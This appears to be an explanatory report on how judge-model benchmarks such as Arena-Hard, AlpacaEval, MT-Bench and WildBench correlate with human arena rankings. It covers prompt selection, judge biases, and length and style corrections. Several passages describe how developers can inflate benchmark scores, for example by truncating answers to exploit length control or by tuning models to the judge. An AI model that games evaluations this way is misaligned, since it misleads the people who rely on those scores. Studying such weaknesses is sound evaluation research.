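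### Many benchmarks, few models

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) used a linear formula to predict human ratings of chat models from their scores on 160 benchmarks and subtests. Paid annotators compared answers from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5 on more than 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. When fitted to all but one of the models, the formula predicted the remaining model's ratings well.

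Schaeffer and colleagues compared only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size. Larger models do better on most tests and please annotators more, so almost any benchmark that improves with size would correlate with the ratings. They also found that three dimensions capture all the correlations between benchmarks and ratings, and read this as a sign of several underlying abilities. But three dimensions would be enough for any four models, because the differences among four points never span more than three dimensions. Ratings for safety and for resistance to prompts that try to elicit harmful or dishonest answers correlated negatively with most benchmarks, so a capability test could mislead a developer who cares about those qualities.

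*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) scored 60 models on 44 tasks, using a judge model to grade the 19 tasks that call for written answers. For the 13 models that also had Arena scores, the unweighted average across tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with those scores. Factor analysis condensed the tasks into eight skills, but the average of the eight skill scores had a correlation of only 0.73. General language understanding and specialist knowledge correlated strongly with Arena scores, while numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning correlated weakly. The task average probably did better because many of the 44 tasks measure general understanding, whereas the skill average gives precision and reasoning the same weight as the other skills.

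Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters favour fluency and confidence over careful reasoning. This is plausible, but 13 models is a small sample to base it on. Of their 44 tasks, the one that correlated most strongly with the arena, at 0.97, requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. If every task had a true correlation of 0.86 and independent errors, the highest measured correlation would still be about 0.96 by chance.

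The studies from 2026 find weaker agreement. *LivingArena* (2026) lists the June 2026 Arena scores of six strong models beside their accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The two sets of scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.71 and a Kendall's tau of 0.47, with four of the 15 pairs of models in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 comes first on MMLU-Pro but third in the arena, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The six models are within 64 Arena points of each other, so some disagreement is expected, and six models are too few to distinguish even a correlation of 0.71 from no correlation.

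Range restriction is a poor explanation for *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected its own human votes on ten models. Their human ratings were spread over 365 points, yet a combined measure of benchmark progress correlated with them at only 0.73. The individual tests varied enormously:

| Test | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
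| HMMT (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten models, neither mathematics result is distinguishable from zero, but *RSI Arena* offers a reason for such mismatches. A model can raise its test score by reasoning at length and then giving a short final answer, whereas voters preferred longer answers, which won 72% of the decisive votes when the two answers differed in length.

In two arenas, adjusting the votes for style did not bring them closer to accuracy. In *RSI Arena*, style control changed the correlation from 0.73 to 0.72. On the French arena compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the human scores for formatting and found slightly lower correlations with all seven capability tests they could check. For GPQA Diamond, the correlation went from 0.75 to 0.74, a change too small to distinguish from none.

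### Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, two new models ranked in opposite order on an index of benchmarks and a live arena. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine sets of tests into its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. On Arena, Muse Wonder scored 1511 and Fable 5.2 scored 1503.

Muse Wonder is easy to confuse with Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version that Meta launched at the same time. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Full scored 56 on the index. If voters had used Full, the gap on the index would be 9 points instead of 21. They probably used the ordinary version, because Meta sells access to it for use in other companies' software and restricts Full to Muse Code subscribers.

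The reasoning setting is a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning effort. At that setting, the model took 45 minutes per task on average, generated almost four times as much text as the median competitor, and needed more than four minutes to produce its first word (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Few arena visitors would wait that long. If Arena runs Fable at a lower setting, its voters are judging a weaker configuration than the one that scored 65. A fair comparison would then use Fable's index score at Arena's setting.

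Vote noise could explain why Muse Wonder ranks above Fable, but not why there is no large gap between them. Muse Wonder's eight-point lead means winning 51% of battles. If each score had an interval of ±10, as Gemini 4 Carbon's did after 4,262 votes, the difference would be 8 ± 14 points. The true gap could then range from 22 points in Muse Wonder's favour to 6 in Fable's. Even with the ±20 typical of a model with only 1,000 votes, Fable could plausibly lead by no more than about 20 points, which would mean winning 53% of battles.

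That leaves at least two explanations besides the settings. Fable's advantage may lie in long, difficult tasks that few visitors bring to a chat window. On easier requests both models succeed, and voters decide on something else. Or voters may prefer Muse Wonder's answers for reasons that Arena's adjustment for length and formatting does not capture. A comparison between Anthropic's own models favours the first explanation, or the settings. Claude Opus 4.6, on the leaderboard since at least June, also stood at 1503 in November, so Fable had no visible lead over an older model from the same company despite topping the index. Voters' liking for Meta's style therefore does not fully explain Fable's result.

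Two models chosen because the index and Arena rank them so differently are also weak evidence about the index as a whole. Among dozens of models, a few such pairs will turn up even when the overall correlation is high. Running Fable on the index at Arena's reasoning effort setting would show how much of the gap comes from that setting. Comparing the two models' votes on Arena's hardest prompts would show whether voters notice Fable's advantage on tasks that need it.

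## Selecting prompts from real conversations

An offline proxy can reuse prompts that visitors typed into a live arena, but a random sample of them makes a weak test because many are so easy that every model answers them well. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) gives "hello" and "what is cake" as real examples. The arena's organisers capped the thousand or so most common prompts, mostly greetings, at 25 copies each, which removed 8.6% of the votes.

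A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much easy prompts weaken a test. Suppose the better of two models wins 70% of comparisons on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones, and one prompt in five is hard. On 250 random prompts, its expected win rate is 54%, with a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so the test will often fail to show which model is better. On 250 hard prompts, the expected rate is 70% with a similar interval, and the difference is obvious.

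### The BenchBuilder pipeline

Li and colleagues developed BenchBuilder to find hard prompts automatically. They used it to build the first version of Arena-Hard, v0.1, from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. It works as follows:

1. Remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and prompts that are not in English.
2. Convert each remaining prompt into a vector representing its meaning, and compress the vectors to fewer dimensions.
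3. Group nearby vectors into clusters, which produced about 4,000 topics.
4. Have a language model, the annotator, decide which of seven qualities each prompt has. The number of qualities is the prompt's score.
5. Keep only prompts that score at least 6, and only clusters with an average score of at least 5.
6. Draw two prompts at random from each of 250 remaining clusters.

The result is 500 prompts, or one in 400 of the original pool.

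The table below applies the seven qualities to an invented prompt: "I run a bakery and have two years of daily sales in a spreadsheet. Write a Python script that forecasts how many croissants to bake each day next week, allowing for weekdays and school holidays, and show me how to test its accuracy."

| Quality | What the annotator looks for | Invented prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A request for a specific output | Yes, a script and a test |
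| Domain knowledge | One or more specific fields | Yes, programming and forecasting |
| Complexity | Several steps, components or variables | Yes, past sales, weekdays and holidays |
| Problem-solving | A need for active problem-solving | Yes |
| Creativity | A need for a creative approach | No |
| Technical accuracy | A need for a technically correct answer | Yes, a bug would spoil the forecast |
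| Real-world application | A link to practical use | Yes |

The prompt scores 6 and passes the threshold for prompts, but it stays in the pool only if its cluster's average score is also high enough. It would be kept in a cluster about sales forecasting with an average of 5.4, but not in a cluster of general baking questions with an average of 3.8. A shorter version, "How many croissants should I bake tomorrow?", has perhaps two of the qualities and would fail the threshold for prompts.

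The cluster threshold is uncertain. LMSYS's April 2024 announcement of Arena-Hard, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, gives it as 6 instead of 5, which would also exclude the forecasting cluster. LMSYS found that topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while vaguer ones such as "Design Styles and Influences" scored low.

A selected prompt can lack at most one of the seven qualities, so the selection strongly favours technical requests. Li and colleagues published ten example prompts with their labels. The four that lack only creativity, and so score 6, are requests for a lettuce nutrient solution recipe, the solution of an integral, graphics code and help with an email server. A request for the opening of a story about a man transported to the 1930s with his iPhone scores only 3, because it needs little specialist knowledge or technical accuracy. The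 only prompt with all seven qualities is a request for a Python script in which each pair of lines rhymes when read aloud.

Drawing two prompts from every chosen cluster also gives each topic equal weight. This stops a few popular topics from filling the test, but it means Arena-Hard does not reflect how often people ask about each topic.

### Does the selection work?

Li and colleagues compared the annotator's labels with the majority vote of three other language models and found 85.6% agreement. The labels are therefore fairly consistent across models, but people might not consider the same prompts hard, and models with similar training could make the same mistakes.

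For ranking chatbots, it matters more whether high-scoring prompts separate models better. LMSYS sampled 50 prompts at each score, collected answers from GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge them. GPT-4 won more often as the prompt score rose, and LMSYS found the same trend when comparing Claude Sonnet with the smaller Claude Haiku, and Mistral Large with the smaller Mixtral. A win rate based on 50 prompts can be off by as much as 14 points either way, so the agreement between the three comparisons is more convincing than any one of them. But the judge model may simply be more decisive about technical questions than human voters are.

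Li and colleagues also tested the selection against human rankings. They ran BenchBuilder on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and took two prompts from each of 125 clusters. They called the result Wild-Hard-Auto and compared it with 250 random WildChat prompts:

| 250 prompts from WildChat | Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | Agreement with confidence |
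|---|---|---|
| Selected by BenchBuilder | 0.915 | 88.6% |
| Drawn at random | 0.455 | 36.4% |

Both sets had the same source and size, so comparing them isolates the effect of selection much better than comparing two unrelated benchmarks would. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the quality scores and how much from spreading the prompts over many topics.

The number of models is also small. LMSYS calculates agreement with confidence using only the pairs of models that the arena can separate, so MT-Bench's agreement can exceed its separability. Under that definition, all four values in the table fit a comparison of ten models in which the arena separated 44 of the 45 pairs. For ten models, the confidence interval for the correlation, by Fisher's method, is 0.67 to 0.98 for the selected prompts and −0.24 to 0.84 for the random ones. Moving one of ten models from first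 place to last reduces a perfect Spearman correlation to 0.455.

The difference in agreement is harder to attribute to one misplaced model. The number of correctly ordered pairs minus confident mistakes was 39 out of 44 for the selected prompts and 16 for the random prompts. A single model appears in only nine pairs, so moving it could not account for the gap of 23. The random set probably left many pairs undecided, as expected from the calculation with easy prompts.

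Like MixEval, Wild-Hard-Auto did well without using any prompts from the arena. The source of the prompts seems to matter less than whether they are difficult enough to expose differences between models.

### The cost of using only hard prompts

Most arena prompts are not hard by BenchBuilder's standard. When Li and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to label more than a million of them in 2024, about 20% scored 6 or more, the threshold for hard. LMArena reported 37% for mid-2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because it had replaced Llama with DeepSeek-V3 as the labelling model. In a test against labels from four other large models, Llama identified 49% of the hard prompts and DeepSeek 60%, with similar rates of false alarms. At those rates, the change of model alone would raise the share of prompts labelled hard from 20% to about 24%. The rest of the increase probably reflects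 a real shift towards harder prompts and more coding, which made up 26% of the mid-2025 data.

The choice of prompts affects how models rank. In May 2024, voters rated Llama 3 8B, a small open model, about as highly as the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts. On hard English prompts, Llama 3 8B ranked much lower, and Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B. People cast all of these votes, so a judge model's bias cannot explain the change.

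On LMSYS's first Arena-Hard v0.1 leaderboard, Llama 3 8B scored 20.6% against that version of GPT-4, which scored 50% by definition because it was the anchor. A developer who used this score to predict Llama's place in the overall English ranking would have badly underestimated it. Some of the gap may come from the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which LMSYS suspected of favouring answers from GPT-4 models.

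Li and colleagues obtained the best-known figure for Arena-Hard, a 98.6% correlation with human preference, by comparing it with a ranking that uses only hard English prompts and adjusts for style. Against the ordinary English ranking, the Spearman correlation was 0.932, though the style adjustment may explain part of the difference. *WildBench* (Lin, 2025), a benchmark of challenging requests from real users, also reports its correlation with arena ratings on hard tasks.

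Adding more hard prompts does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of performance on hard prompts, which may still differ from the overall ranking. A small random sample of arena prompts gives imprecise results, but it stays representative as it grows, and the results become more precise. For a developer building a coding assistant, performance on hard prompts may be more useful to know than the overall ranking.

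In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that training on arena data could improve a model's performance by 112%, as measured on Arena-Hard. LMArena, which runs the arena, had promoted Arena-Hard as a substitute for it, but objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this was "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The objection is reasonable, because a test can rank existing models much as voters do and still exaggerate how much voters would value a particular change in training.

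#### Arena-Hard v2.0

LMArena partly corrected the technical bias in 2025 with Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 new hard prompts, on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts from Chatbot Arena, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). Each part has its own score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the open model Athene-V2-Chat scored 14.3% on the hard prompts and 24.2% on the creative ones. The interval was about ±1.2 points for the hard part and ±2 for the creative part, which has half as many prompts.

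Separate scores let a developer see whether a model has improved at coding and become worse at fiction, but together they do not predict the overall ranking. Creative prompts make up a third of v2.0 but only 12% of the mid-2025 arena data. A developer could reweight the two parts, but at least 51% of the arena's prompts were neither hard nor creative, and v2.0 has no section for them.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and a balanced alternative

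Before BenchBuilder, proxies mostly used smaller or more general collections of prompts. MT-Bench has 80 hand-written questions, each with a follow-up, for a total of 160 prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes how version 2.0 pairs each one with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo for comparison. LMSYS compared both with Arena-Hard on 20 models in April 2024, using the ordinary English ranking as the reference:

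| Test set | Prompts | Spearman correlation | Separability | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | 0.913 | 22.6% | 26.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 805 | 0.908 | 83.2% | 81.2% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | 0.941 | 87.4% | 89.1% |

The three correlations are too close to distinguish with 20 models. The benchmarks differ greatly in separability, but hard prompts do not fully explain this difference. AlpacaEval consists mainly of general chat requests, yet it separates almost as many pairs of models as Arena-Hard does. MT-Bench's low separability must therefore be largely due to its small number of prompts and its scoring, which rates each answer on its own instead of comparing two. However, MT-Bench includes follow-up questions, which Arena-Hard lacks. Multi-turn conversations made up 18% of LMArena's mid-2025 data.

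*Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test set meant to cover more subjects and languages. The paper criticises AlpacaEval for having few prompts on law, medicine, finance, coding or mathematics, and Arena-Hard for having too many on coding. The new set has 1,573 prompts in 14 categories: those five subjects, eight languages other than English, and a general category.

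To build it, they collected prompts from public datasets and labelled a small sample by hand. They gave each remaining prompt the category of its 40 nearest labelled neighbours, again using vectors to compare meanings. Prompts that did not clearly fit a category went into the general one. They then drew about 100 prompts per category, removed nonsensical or very long ones, and added prompts to categories that had become too small. BenchBuilder, by contrast, finds topics automatically and filters for difficulty, so a subject such as law may not appear.

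Raju and colleagues compared the three test sets on ten models, ranging from GPT-4o to Llama 3 8B:

| Test set | Separability | Agreement with confidence | Reported Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju and colleagues | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0.915 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 80.0% | 75.5% | 0.187 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 73.3% | 64.4% | 0.297 |

The balanced set separated 38 of the 45 pairs of models and put all 38 in the same order as Chatbot Arena. The correlation of 0.187 for Arena-Hard must be an error, because an agreement of 75.5% means that it ordered at least 34 of the 45 pairs correctly, and with ten models this guarantees a Spearman correlation of at least 0.33. The two agreement figures suggest that the balanced set's advantage is much smaller than the correlations imply, equivalent to four pairs.

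Those four pairs may have little to do with the balance of subjects. The new set has three times as many prompts as Arena-Hard and uses a different judge model (GPT-4o) with revised instructions. When Raju and colleagues kept their prompts but replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, agreement fell to 75.5%, the same as for Arena-Hard. To show that balance helps, they would have needed to run both sets with the same judge, instructions and number of prompts.

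A balanced set can also show how models compare within a single field, though less precisely. With about 100 prompts in each category, separability based on win rates ranged from 69% for medicine to 78% for Slovenian and general prompts. A hospital choosing between two similar models would need many more medical prompts.

#### Prompts in other languages

BenchBuilder discarded all non-English prompts when it produced Arena-Hard v0.1. The same filter would remove a larger share of LMArena's mid-2025 conversations, because only slightly more than half were in English, whereas English had earlier made up 77% of the arena's conversations.

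The simplest remedy is to translate the English prompts, as Cohere did by machine-translating Arena-Hard to make M-Arena-Hard. The tasks are then the same in every language, so differences in a model's scores are easier to attribute to its command of the language. But the prompts still reflect what English-speaking visitors wanted to know. Someone in Japan might ask for help with a formal letter to a client or a Japanese tax return, and a translated set is unlikely to contain either. Prompts from native speakers would cover such requests, and a developer could select them by running BenchBuilder on, for instance, the French conversations in compar:IA. The French and Japanese sets would then contain different tasks, though, so a model's scores on them would no longer be directly comparable.

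Multilingual prompts can also expose problems in the scoring. Raju and colleagues found that their judge sometimes rated a detailed answer in English above a concise one in Hungarian, even though the prompt specified Hungarian. They had to instruct the judge to penalise answers in the wrong language.

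## Scoring open-ended answers with a judge model

A judge model can grade answers one at a time or compare two. In a comparison, it may report just which answer it prefers, or also how strongly it prefers it. Developers then turn the verdicts into a score and often correct that score for length and formatting. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench differ in these respects. Researchers have also checked them against different versions of the human ranking, which explains part of the spread in the published correlations.

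### Grading one answer or comparing two

MT-Bench uses the simplest method, in which GPT-4 grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10 and a model's score is its average grade. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted that grading scales better with the number of models than comparing every pair, which takes 190 comparisons per question for 20 models. They also warned that grades can miss small differences and may shift if the judge changes.

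Judge models' grades tend to bunch near the top of the scale. *Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists MT-Bench scores beside Chatbot Arena's English scores from June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.20 on MT-Bench and Claude 3 Haiku scored 9.10, but their Arena scores were 88 points apart, which implies Sonnet would win 62% of their battles.

Comparing two answers directly makes small differences easier to see, but a judge may favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and showed each pair of answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 on 46%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The bias is probably weaker on ordinary pairs, because these answers came from the same model and many were nearly equal in quality. To correct for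 it, Zheng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders, counted a win only if the same answer won twice, and treated contradictory verdicts as a tie. Randomising the order instead takes half as many judgements and lets the errors cancel out over many prompts.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems, including some it could solve when asked directly. In 20 judgements on ten problems, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution.

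### AlpacaEval's probabilities

AlpacaEval compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge, and randomises the order of the two answers. Its score is based on the probability that the judge assigns to preferring the tested model's answer, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the model wins two of the three comparisons, or 67%, but AlpacaEval averages the probabilities and gives it 60%.

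### Arena-Hard's five verdicts

Arena-Hard asks more of its judge, which was GPT-4 Turbo in the original version. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt.
2. It compares the two models' answers with its own and corrects any mistakes it finds.
3. It considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, then looks at creativity, where the prompt needs it, and at missing information.
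4. It chooses one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better.
5. It repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order.

The 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts and convert each model's strength into an expected win rate against the anchor, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Strong verdicts count more than slight ones, so a serious failure lowers a model's score more than a narrow loss does.

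Suppose that on the invented bakery prompt, a new model, M, writes a working forecast, while the anchor's script mishandles school holidays but has a clearer explanation. When M's answer comes first, the judge detects the bug and rates M significantly better. When the anchor's answer comes first, the judge misses the bug and rates the anchor slightly better. If a "significantly better" verdict counts as three ordinary wins, M has three wins and one loss on this prompt, or 75%. The stricter rule in the MT-Bench paper would count the contradictory verdicts as a tie.

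M's only opponent is the anchor, so the Bradley–Terry fit reproduces M's share of the weighted wins. If M has 840 of the 1,400 weighted wins on the other 499 prompts, its win rate is 60%. The bakery prompt raises this to 843 of 1,404, or 60.04%. Two strong wins would have raised it to 60.17%.

This weighting makes Arena-Hard's win rate different from a live arena's. A model that wins strongly on 40% of prompts and loses narrowly on the other 60% has an Arena-Hard win rate of 67%, but it would lose 60% of its battles in a live arena, where every vote counts the same.

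The judge's own randomness matters little by comparison. LMSYS judged GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers three times and obtained win rates of 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%, while the confidence interval for each model was about ±2 points.

### WildBench's checklists

WildBench has 1,024 tasks from real conversations and gives the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each one. The checklists combine suggestions from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and were then reviewed by hand. One task asks for a long, poetic essay on the G20 summit. Two of the questions on its checklist are whether the essay has more than 1,200 words and whether it refers to ancient Indian history.

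The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist to produce two scores. For WB-Score, it lists an answer's strengths and weaknesses and gives a grade from 1 to 10. Rescaling turns a 5, the grade for a borderline acceptable answer, into 0. For WB-Reward, the judge compares the answer with one from another model. A much better answer scores 1, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, while losses score −0.5 or −1. WB-Reward is the average score against three opponent models of different strengths.

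Checklists seem to help a little. Removing them lowered WB-Score's Pearson correlation with Arena scores from 0.925 to 0.905, but a difference that small isn't convincing with 14 models.

### Correcting for length

Judge models can prefer a longer answer even when it adds nothing new. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

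A single line of instructions can exploit this preference on AlpacaEval, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for shorter or more detailed answers and compared them with its ordinary ones:

| Instruction | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

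The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preference between model $m$ and the baseline $b$ on prompt $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula has three parts:

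- **Model strength.** $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in strength between the two models.
- **Length.** $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length between the answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each additional sentence matters less.
- **Prompt difficulty.** $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how much this affects the comparison with model $m$.

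Dubois and colleagues first estimate $\gamma_x$ from all models together. They then fit $\theta_m$, $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the others' scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts.

For example, suppose that $\theta_m-\theta_b=-0.4$ and $\phi_m=0.8$, the prompt term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term adds 0.61, which raises the model's chance of winning from 40% to 55%.

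Length control raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models. Chatbot Arena's human ranking was not adjusted for style. The improvement was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 in a resampling test).

Removing the judge's bias toward long answers improved the match with human voters, even though those voters also like long answers. A likely reason is that the makers of some open models had, deliberately or not, tuned them to produce answers the judge would score highly. After the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Snorkel-Mistral, an open model whose answers were more than a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell eight.

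Developers can still manipulate the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4 answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length and predicted high win rates at equal length. This raised the corrected win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% after they limited the size of $\phi_m$.

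Another problem is that longer answers may deserve to win. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, 2025) found that length affects a judge's preferences through the amount of information in an answer. Setting the length term to zero therefore also removes credit for useful detail. Hu instead proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

### Style control

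Human votes need a similar correction if a leaderboard is meant to measure more than voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control for Chatbot Arena, which adds answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists as features in the Bradley–Terry model.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\left(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right)$$

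Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, divided by their sum and then put on a common scale. A 20-word gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The fit estimates the model strengths $\theta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together from all the votes. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, which is equivalent to setting the style terms to zero. Style control uses the same coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length effect for each.

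Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale has a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains the equivalent of 43 Arena points, more than the 26 points that separate the top ten models of November 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

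In the overall ranking, the correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautioned that these results are observational. If step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more accurate, style control may count part of the gain in accuracy as an effect of style.

Li and colleagues applied the same formula to Arena-Hard's verdicts, using the density of headers, bold text and lists instead of their number. To test it, they told models to give more detailed answers:

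| Model and instruction | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, more detail | 80.0 | 71.2 |

Style control removed the advantage of extra detail, but it seems to have overcorrected for Gemini. Gemini's longer answers scored only 1.4 points above its ordinary ones before the correction and 4.3 points below them afterward. This can happen when style control applies the same length coefficient to models that benefit from length to different degrees.

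### The 2024 validation

Li and colleagues compared three proxies with the ordinary English ranking of April 13, 2024, on 20 models:

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench has by far the lowest agreement with confidence because it leaves most model pairs undecided. Its Brier score is still better than AlpacaEval's, because the score penalizes AlpacaEval's confident mistakes more than MT-Bench's many uncertain predictions.

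For comparison, LMSYS calculated a Brier score of 0.08 for 20,000 randomly chosen human battles between the same models. By this measure, Arena-Hard predicted the full human ranking about as well as that sample did.

The 20 models in these results varied much more in score than today's leaders do. They included GPT-4 Turbo and Tulu 2 70B, which were 152 points apart on hard English prompts in May 2024, about six times the spread of the top ten in November 2026.

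The results also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the Arena-Hard comparison with others:

| Judge | Spearman correlation | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined | 0.965 | 91.5% |

LMSYS read cases where Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed as judges. Claude rarely rated an answer "significantly better", and it treated errors in code and mathematics as minor even when they ruined the result. Arena-Hard's five levels are of little use if the judge avoids the two extremes. Claude also scored Claude models 11 to 17 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, but self-preference cannot fully explain this, because it scored the open models Yi 34B and Starling 7B more than 20 points higher.

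On WildBench, by contrast, Lin found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked models very similarly. WildBench's checklists may make judges more consistent by specifying what to look for, but the benchmark differs from Arena-Hard in too many other ways to be sure. Running Arena-Hard's prompts with and without checklists would test this directly.

#### Where the 98.6% comes from

The 98.6% correlation in the summary of Li and colleagues' paper depends on changing the judge's scores as well as the human ranking:

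| Judge's scores | Human ranking | Spearman correlation | Agreement with confidence | Pairs in opposite order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All English prompts | 0.932 | 90.9% | 19 |
| Ordinary | Hard English prompts | 0.967 | 98.6% | 12 |
| Ordinary | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.949 | 94.4% | 14 |
| Style-controlled | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | 0.986 | 98.6% | 6 |

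The last column follows from the Kendall's tau values that Li and colleagues report. Using only votes on hard prompts removes 7 of the 19 disagreements, which is reasonable because Arena-Hard consists of hard prompts. Applying style control to the human votes alone adds 2 disagreements, probably because the uncorrected judge's scores reflect some of the same style preferences as the votes. Applying it to both the votes and the judge's scores leaves 6 disagreements.

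The last row shows that Arena-Hard can predict how people rank models on difficult English prompts once the rankings are adjusted for length and formatting (style control). The overall text leaderboard also applies style control, but it includes easy prompts and other languages.

### Arena-Hard in other studies

Other researchers have measured Arena-Hard's correlation while promoting their own methods. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, had models debate each other before a committee of judges and used Arena-Hard for comparison.

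| Study | Models | Human ranking | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 | English, April 2024 | 0.932 |
| Luo and colleagues | 23 | English, June 2024 | 0.904 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 | English | 0.857 |
| Lin | 14 | Hard English, May 2024 | 0.965 |

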